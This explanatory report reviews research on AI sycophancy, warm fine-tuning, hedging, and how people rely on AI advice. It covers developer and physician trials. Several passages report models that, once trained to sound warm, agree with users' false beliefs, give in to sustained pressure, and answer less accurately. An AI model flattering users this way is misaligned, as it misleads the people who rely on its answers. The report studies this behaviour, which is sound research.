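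The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference in trust may come from people disliking criticism. The researchers found that people often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. Whether someone was "in the wrong" was also a community's judgment, not a checkable fact, and the experiments recorded what people intended to do straight after the conversation but did not track what they did in the following weeks. Even so, participants trusted the chatbot more when it gave them less reason to reconsider, so a company that judged its product by trust ratings and return visits would have chosen the sycophantic version.

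### Five models trained to sound warm

Warmth might still reduce accuracy on factual questions, which have right answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models from 2024. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer tone while keeping the facts the same. The new replies had more empathy, reassurance and use of "we". The researchers then fine-tuned each model on these replies, continuing its training on this small set of examples.

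The researchers compared the original and warm versions on four sets of questions. Three had 500 questions each: TriviaQA on general knowledge, TruthfulQA on common misconceptions, and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that the researchers reworded as questions about a relative. The fourth had 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. When asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, for instance, one original model answered that he killed himself in Berlin, while its warm version answered that "many believe" he escaped. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives both answers.

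Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between models and question sets, the average rise was 7.43 points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so the increase was relatively large on some tasks.

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the user expressed admiration for the model, it shrank to 5.2. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. Sycophancy doesn't explain all 11 points, because the warm models made more errors even when users stated no belief. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and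 Rocher, 2025), the preprint of the same study, reports that false beliefs widened the gap by 3.4 points.

### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The abstract of the Nature article gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, and the university's press release repeats this as a general finding. That range doesn't match an average increase of 7.43 points. The article doesn't explain the range, but the preprint's results for each model suggest that it describes the worse cases. The table gives the increase in percentage points, averaged over the four question sets.

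| Model | Plain question | False belief | Sadness | Sadness and false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |

The researchers tested 18 kinds of message on each of five models. The increase exceeded 10 points in about a third of the 90 combinations, nearly all involving Qwen-32B or Mistral-Small. The largest increase was 27.5 points, for Qwen-32B. GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the study, stayed between about 2 and 8 points. Sadness widened the gap for three models and narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. The average increase of about 7 points summarizes the study better than "10 to 30", although it hides large differences between models.

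### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the examples are about, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked for causes other than warmth, starting with a loss of general ability. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, except for Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Most of the warm models therefore seem to have kept their knowledge but used it less well in open-ended answers.

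The second possible explanation was length. The warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and longer answers were slightly more accurate. But controlling for length reduced the gap only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

In the most important control, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and the type of message, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Fine-tuning on those conversations was therefore not enough to cause the loss of accuracy in these three models. But cold replies differ from warm ones in directness as well as emotion, and the researchers made no cold version of Mistral-Small, which had the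 largest increase in errors on plain questions.

Instructing a model to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than training it to be warm. In the preprint, the instruction raised Qwen-32B's errors by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief. The same instruction reduced Llama-70B's errors on plain questions by 4.4 points, so warmth doesn't always make a model less accurate.

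The scoring also left out refusals, except on the disinformation questions, where a refusal counted as correct. This matters for the two Llama models. The original Llama-70B declined medical questions 633 times and its warm version 50 times. Counting these refusals as incorrect would narrow the gap on medical questions.

The study can't show how much accuracy commercial models lose when developers make them warmer. Developers can reward correctness and friendliness in the same training run, whereas the study's models only imitated warm examples. The study also doesn't test training on approval, because nobody rated the answers. Messages that combine a factual question, a personal disclosure and a false belief may also be rare in ordinary use. But Ibrahim and colleagues expect many makers of companion and counselling apps to use simple fine-tuning like theirs, and those apps attract the kind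 of message that caused the most errors.

### Training for warmth and accuracy together

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues replied to the warmth study in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, arguing that much of the damage comes from training a model on general chat and then testing it on very different tasks. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, training one version on the original replies (neutral) and another on warm rewrites. Each cell shows the percentage of questions answered correctly before fine-tuning, after neutral fine-tuning and after warm fine-tuning.

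| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 / 65 / 65 | 66 / 64 / 60 | 59 / 57 / 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82 / 73 / 76 | 54 / 49 / 45 | 66 / 63 / 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73 / 70 / 71 | 49 / 35 / 44 | 68 / 58 / 59 |

Averaged over the table, neutral fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 6.3 points and warm fine-tuning by 5.9, so making these models warmer did not reduce their accuracy on these questions any further than neutral fine-tuning did.

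This is hard to reconcile with the results for the cold models, which lost little or no accuracy, but differences between the two experiments could explain it. The cold models were at least four times larger and were trained on about a tenth as many conversations. They also learned from GPT-4o's rewrites, while the neutral models learned from ChatGPT's original replies. Repeating the neutral experiment with the larger models would show whether the objection applies to them.

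Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that matched the tasks in their tests. They made one version in which every reply was warm and another in which the tone was direct for mathematics, firm for users' mistaken claims, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Even training on the all-warm version changed accuracy on the three question sets in the table by no more than 3 points.

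The same experiment also gives reason for caution about warmth. One test checked whether a model under pressure would contradict what it otherwise treated as true. Scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models that were warm throughout. With tone matched to the subject, one model gained 20 points and the other two lost 8 and 6. Both versions of the training set used the same questions, so a uniformly warm tone does seem to have made the models less honest than a varied one. But the training set had no neutral version, so the experiment can't show how much warmth reduced honesty compared with no change of tone.

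The accurate models were also not always much warmer. On a test of replies to people seeking counselling, Llama's empathy score rose from 3.47 to 3.61 with the matched training set, compared with 4.28 after warm training on general chat. Other measures of empathy showed more consistent gains for the uniformly warm versions, but part of their preserved accuracy may still reflect a smaller change in tone.

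Prompting a model to be warm selectively can also help preserve accuracy, without any training. A prompt that made GPT-4o mini warm in every reply cut its TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%. A prompt that asked for warmth about feelings and directness about facts gave the best TriviaQA score of the eight prompts Shi and colleagues tried. On a separate test of sycophancy, however, the model sided with the user in at least 89% of cases with every prompt.

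Measuring warmth and sycophancy on one scale can hide such improvements, because a test may count any sympathy as sycophancy. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores them separately. Its example is a user who believes the earth is flat and whose friends have just humiliated them for it. A good reply says the earth is round and acknowledges that the experience was painful. A reply can fail by agreeing that the earth is flat, or by giving a physics lecture that ignores the humiliation.

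Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models on a benchmark of 500 scenarios, in which a simulated user sends five messages and adapts the pressure to the assistant's replies. The benchmark penalizes models for giving in to insistence and for refusing to change their answers when the user presents good evidence. A language model does the scoring, so the results depend partly on how much sympathy it rates as appropriate. The tested models tended to give in under sustained pressure. Instructions to put accuracy first made them less sycophantic but also colder, so a developer who measured only sycophancy would have seen an improvement and missed the loss of warmth.

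## Does admitting uncertainty lower trust or correct it?

An assistant that puts accuracy ahead of pleasing its users must sometimes admit that it isn't sure. Product teams worry that hedged answers sound incompetent and drive people to a more confident competitor. The opposing view is that admitting uncertainty corrects trust, because users who know which answers are uncertain can check those and accept the rest. A fall in trust ratings would fit both views. To decide between them, we also need to know how many wrong answers people accept, how many right answers they reject and how much time they spend.

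### What users can't see

A model often has information about its own reliability that doesn't reach the user. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap with 301 people and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini). In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's ordinary answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which participants never saw.

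For a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, while participants' estimates were higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right.

In the second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure the wording sounded. Long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words, and short ones made them more confident than a bare "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

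People responded to expressions of doubt. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers selected these cases after the fact, so nobody used a system that matched its wording to its confidence.

On the multiple-choice questions, wording that matched the model's confidence didn't make participants' own answers more accurate. Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is therefore more useful to people who can look up the correct one.

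### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and allowed them to use any source. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional search engine, and half of these answers were wrong. The researchers adapted the answers from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023.

One group saw first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") on half the answers, and another saw impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so participants could not use the hedges to tell which answers were wrong.

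| | No AI | AI, no doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answers right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Belief that it is trustworthy (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |

When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people were less willing to use it, as product teams fear. One participant found it "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it". But people who saw these expressions of doubt also scored about nine percentage points higher on accuracy than those who saw none, and they took no longer. Their beliefs about the system's competence and honesty hardly changed. A company that chose between the two designs by people's willingness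 to use them would have picked the one that led to more mistakes.

Doubt worded impersonally didn't make people less willing to use the system, but its effects on agreement and accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. People who saw this wording were more likely to blame the difficulty of the question or conflicting information, while those who saw "I'm not sure" were more likely to blame the system's limits.

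### Doubt that tracks errors and doubt that doesn't

Because the hedges were random, the experiment also shows how people react to doubt that carries no information. The next table compares hedged and unhedged answers within each group.

| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 7.8% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 10.8% | 48.0% |
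| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 5.2% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 16.9% | 52.0% |

In both groups, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers were hedged, but they also rejected more right ones. On balance, that helps if the system is wrong half the time, but it would hurt users of a more accurate system. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 questions right and expresses impersonal doubt about every answer. If people react as they did in the experiment, they will accept about 1.5 fewer wrong answers and reject about 10.5 more right ones. With first-person doubt, the figures are about 0.8 and 2.7.

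Now suppose the impersonal hedge appears on eight of the ten wrong answers and five of the 90 right ones. People would accept about 1.2 fewer wrong answers and reject about 0.6 more right ones. These calculations use estimates from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error, and people might respond more strongly to hedges that had proved reliable. Still, they show why a standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes" can't replace hedging selectively. The notice is the same under every answer, so it can make people more cautious in general but can't help them choose which answer to check. The remedies that Bo and colleagues tried on GPT-4o's advice included a persistent disclaimer, and the results were mostly disappointing.

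In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested uncertainty warnings that tracked errors. They had 120 people use a search tool built on GPT-3 to compare pairs of SUVs for a delivery business and choose the one with more cargo space relative to its length. In two of its three versions, the tool highlighted a figure in red if GPT-3 had given it a probability of 50% or less. The tool handled the first two comparisons well, but in the third its first reply often contained a wrong figure.

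In the third comparison, 26% of people chose the right car without highlighting, 53% with doubtful figures highlighted in red, and 58% with confident figures also highlighted in green. Most people who saw highlighting searched again before deciding, which took some extra time. Accuracy on the two easy comparisons was similar in all versions, so there was no sign that highlighting led people to reject right answers.

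Highlighting slightly lowered ratings of the tool's reliability, from 4.1 out of 5 to 3.8 (red only) and 4.0 (red and green). Ratings of the search experience fell from 4.2 to 3.9 and 3.7. None of these drops was statistically significant, but two came close, so highlighting may still reduce satisfaction a little. The set-up also favoured highlighting, because the researchers arranged for the errors to come with low confidence and for a second search to return the right figures, whereas a real tool might repeat its mistake.

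Users may not notice that they need such warnings. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 90 people made similar choices using either a tool built on GPT-3.5 or a traditional search engine. Those using the GPT-3.5 tool took an average of 1.6 minutes, compared with 3.4 for search-engine users, and rated the experience 4.41, compared with 3.10. On the comparison where the tool tended to err, 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search-engine users. Yet both groups rated their results about equally reliable.

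Hedges based on a model's own uncertainty are less precise than hedges placed by someone who knows the answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared the two in dialogues between people and an AI partner. When the researchers hedged only the AI's 36 incorrect turns, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct turns fell from 79% to 74%, a difference that could be chance. When the hedges instead followed the AI's own uncertainty, they landed on 29 incorrect turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by about 16 points on the hedged errors and 18 points on correct turns overall. Neither fall was statistically significant, but the estimates suggest that hedging correct turns can cancel out much of the benefit of hedging incorrect ones.

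### When the confidence signal is wrong

Wording strongly influences whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, and on those that began "I'm completely sure it's" 92% of the time. Even the similar phrases "I'm fairly sure it's" and "I'm pretty sure it's" had different rates, 68% and 52%.

Models don't hedge reliably. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models that weren't asked to express doubt hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. A user who checked only the hedged answers would therefore miss about three-quarters of the errors.

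In Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment, users did not appear to treat the absence of a hedge as a sign that an answer was safe. People who saw impersonal hedges on other answers accepted 67.2% of the unhedged wrong ones, compared with 67.0% for people who saw no hedges at all. People who saw first-person hedges accepted only 56.4%, so "I'm not sure" may have made them warier of the whole system. The hedges were random, though, and people might learn to trust unhedged answers more if the hedges seemed meaningful.

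More detailed signals aren't necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw each word shaded by the model's uncertainty about it. A control group saw no scores. The researchers used whatever scores the models and standard methods produced, without selecting for quality.

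Shading the words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose for wrong answers (from 51.7% to 57.3%) about as much as for right ones (from 82.7% to 88.6%). A model can assign a high probability to its next word even if the sentence is false, so an answer with little shading may look more reliable than it is.

Scores for each step didn't raise agreement, but they reduced checking. People clicked links in 31.8% of cases instead of 55.7%, and searched the web in 24.7% instead of 34.2%. They were also less confident in their own answers. None of the displays improved accuracy or changed the time people took, and final ratings of the system didn't differ. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that the scores were overconfident, which would explain why users gained nothing from them. The experiment used a small, older model, so better-calibrated scores from a newer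 model might give a different result.

### First impressions and later trust

If admitting uncertainty lowers trust, the effect could be brief or lasting. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults who use AI a screenshot of one chatbot reply about gardening, physics or a medicine. The reply was right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage, links to sources, another indicator or none. People rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the reply was right.

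At first, people rated the accuracy of replies with a high-confidence signal at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those with a low-confidence signal. Correct replies also scored 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The confidence signal therefore affected people's ratings as much as actual accuracy did, even though the researchers had assigned it regardless of whether a reply was correct. One of the incorrect replies gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high.

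Once people knew whether the reply was right, the type of indicator, or having none, made no detectable difference to their trust or overall impression. Among those who saw a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points if the reply was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong replies, trust fell more after a high-confidence signal (0.57) than after a low-confidence one (0.41). In interviews beforehand, people said low confidence in a right answer would be confusing but acceptable, while high confidence in a wrong answer would put them off using the system.

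These results suggest that the worry about hedging lowering trust applies mostly to first impressions, and that being wrong loses far more trust than hedging does. But in ordinary use, people don't see the right answer on the next screen. If they rarely discover mistakes, a company may benefit from confident wording for a long time. Reactions to a single screenshot also don't show how people would react to a chatbot that hedges every day.

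Another problem, according to the interviews, is that people disagree about what confidence means. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought a very confident system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to check it again. Even an accurate "85%" could discourage that user from checking.

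### Explanations and source links

Showing evidence avoids some of these problems because users can judge it for themselves. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model. Half the answers were wrong, and each came alone, with an explanation, with three source links, or with both.

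| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Minutes spent, right answers | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Minutes spent, wrong answers | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| Rating of justification (1–7), right answers | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
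| Rating of justification (1–7), wrong answers | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |

Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, and people thought explanations of wrong answers were just as good as explanations of right ones. Source links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Links also slowed people down, especially when the answer was wrong, probably because they had to resolve a conflict between the answer and the source. People still found the answers no less satisfying. After a right answer, 34% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question when they saw links without an explanation, compared with 71% when they saw only the answer.

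The best design depends on how accurate the system is. If people react as they did here, they would make more right decisions with links alone than with links and an explanation only if the system were right less than about 57% of the time. At 90% accuracy, they would get about 69% of questions right with links alone and 74% with both, because accepting right answers then matters more than catching wrong ones. These figures may not carry over to other questions, because the researchers picked ones that most people get wrong unaided. That is why people accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw no evidence.

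Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When people did click, they got 60.1% of questions right and spent 2.11 minutes, compared with 49.2% and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. The links may not explain the whole difference, because more careful people may click more. *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions* (Belosevic, 2025), a review of 60 papers, likewise concludes that it is often unclear whether people benefit from verification features or ignore them.

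Links can affect trust even when users don't open them. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants found answers more credible just because they included sources, and 29 said they had rejected answers without any. The links in that experiment were real and relevant, but earlier research summarized in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found that citations can raise trust even when they do little to support the answer. Providing poor links may therefore be worse than providing no links.

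Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One supported a "yes" answer to the question of whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. With only three contradictory explanations, other features of those questions may account for some of the difference. Software that highlighted contradictions might help more people notice them.

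### Making people answer first

Designers can also use cognitive forcing, which slows users down, for example by having them commit to an answer before they see the assistant's. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, this may curb over-reliance, but it takes effort. The extra step applies to every question, including the many the assistant answers correctly, whereas a selective warning interrupts users only when something looks wrong.

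Committing to an answer first may also make people stick to it, as in the hotel-review experiment. People who have no idea of the answer have to guess, and may then defend the guess.

Such users may do better if they can start with "I don't know", because people seldom choose it once AI advice is available. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), offering advice sharply reduced how often people declined to answer, even though they still could. The effect persisted when people earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. An assistant that asks for the user's view first could accept "I don't know", then show its sources before its answer.

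## Do professionals decide better with a more accurate model?

In experiments, people usually do better with AI than without it, but often worse than the AI would do alone. Some professionals have done worse with AI than without it. Most participants in the experiments on hedging and source links were answering questions outside their own field, whereas software developers and doctors know their subject and might be expected to keep a model's good suggestions and reject the bad ones. If they always did, a more accurate model would improve their work too.

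### Accuracy on the cases that matter

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) argued that the most accurate model isn't always the best one to work with. They analysed a simple form of teamwork where a person sees a model's recommendation and its confidence, then either accepts the recommendation or solves the problem alone. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. A person who solves the problem alone also loses λ points for the effort, and is right with probability a.

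If the model's confidence is p, accepting has an expected value of p − β(1 − p). Solving the problem has an expected value of a − β(1 − a) − λ. Accepting is at least as good when

p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

Suppose an expert is always right, a right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and solving a problem without the model takes half a point of effort. The expert should then accept a recommendation when the model is at least 75% confident. Below 75%, the expert ignores the recommendation, so the model's accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the team's score. The two models in this table are invented.

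| Per 100 cases | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right when at least 75% confident | 30 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| Right when less confident | 52 of 70 | 20 of 40 |
| Model's accuracy | 82% | 80% |
| Cases the expert has to solve | 70 | 40 |
| Team's points | 65 | 80 |

Every final decision is correct with either model, but Y, the slightly less accurate one, saves the expert from working through 30 cases.

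Bansal and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to maximize the team's expected score rather than the classifiers' own accuracy. On artificial data that resembled their example, one classifier's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3%, while the team's average score rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On four real datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the expected score usually rose, but the team's actual score fell on all four.

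These tests involved no human participants and assumed an expert who was always right and always followed the formula. They therefore show that a less accurate model can help an expert more than a more accurate one, but not that this happens often. The classifiers are also much older than current language models, which often give no usable confidence figure with their answers.

### Better than the person, worse than the AI

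*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. It expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Compared with the better of the two, combinations did worse on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image (g = 0.19). Only 34 results came from creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

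People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so its accuracy can't explain the different results. If people had accepted or rejected its answers at random, the combined score for birds would have been between 73% and 81%. The actual combined score was 90%, so people must have had some idea of when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

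This finding is consistent with a better AI improving people's decisions. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time alone and overrides a fifth of a model's recommendations, without being able to tell which ones are wrong. With a model that is right 80% of the time, the doctor's final decisions are right 78% of the time. With a 95% accurate model, they are right 90% of the time. The better model helps the doctor more, but leaves the doctor 5 percentage points behind the model instead of 2. In the experiments, too, working with an AI improved people's performance more when the AI was better at the task than they were.

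The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published an update in *AutoAnalysis* on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35).

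The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of just 30 papers at each stage. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind the newest models.

People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. In most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, both made the whole decision and the person had the final word. Paid online workers also gained less from AI than other participants did, so experiments that recruit them may understate how much AI helps professionals.

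### Developers who thought they were faster

Professionals also need to notice whether a tool is helping them. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this with 16 software developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The developers had worked on large, well-known open-source projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

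The developers listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip for each task then determined whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Source | Change in time when AI was allowed |
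|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken the developers an hour without AI took about 71 minutes when they were allowed to use it, but they believed afterwards that it had taken 48. They had recorded the time for each task themselves, so their overall impression contradicted their own records. If a company had asked them whether the tool was worth paying for, they would have wrongly said that it saved a fifth of their time.

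The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%). The result is also specific to people who know a large project very well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their code and the AI's unreliable suggestions. Beginners, or experts working on unfamiliar code, might have gained from the same tools.

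METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools from August 2025. Its update (METR, 2026) covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and they now finished tasks 18% faster when they could use AI. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR regards these figures as unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, especially now that the pay was only $50 an hour, so some of the keenest AI users declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it. Task times had also become harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers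 up by early 2026, but these data are weak evidence of how much.

Surveys give much larger figures. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what it had been. People may use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive chart.

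METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in value. Of seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures, two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. About 2% of the people contacted by email responded to the survey, so its respondents may be unusually keen on AI.

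Findings on output also conflict. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, a 2026 study of coding tools at Microsoft, reviews earlier field experiments. Some found no significant change in how many code changes developers completed, while another found a significant rise. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes research in which developers with AI wrote much more code but didn't release as much new software. Faster coding doesn't speed up releases if something else, such as code review, is holding them up.

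### Physicians who gained little from GPT-4

Doctors have shown a similar gap between what a model can do and what they get from it. In a randomized trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored both the physicians' reasoning and whether they reached the right diagnosis.

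Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Access to the model therefore gave physicians almost none of that 16-point advantage.

This may be partly because the researchers wrote careful instructions for GPT-4 when they tested it alone, while the physicians had no training in how to prompt it. The written cases also gave the model an advantage, because someone had already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. GPT-4 is now an old model, and we can't infer from the trial how physicians would do with a current one.

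### Physicians who followed wrong advice

Automation bias is a risk even for people with training in AI. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six invented cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group saw recommendations without errors, while the other saw recommendations into which the researchers had inserted serious errors in three cases. Decentrialz's trial listing, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, names Lahore University of Management Sciences as the lead sponsor.

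*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free model advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

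Every physician in the trial had access to the model, so we can't tell whether those with flawed advice did worse than they would have without it. The model's errors still affected physicians' decisions, even though using it was voluntary and they had taken a course that covered AI's limits. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

### A second check in Kenyan clinics

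Written cases don't test how clinicians make decisions while other patients are waiting. A better test comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. Penda built AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes for mistakes during the visit.

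A green tick means the tool has found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can read or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before going on but still makes every decision.

Michigan Public (2026) describes one case in which AI Consult seems to have helped. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest. She credits the tool with helping her recognize a possible heart defect, which she says she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment.

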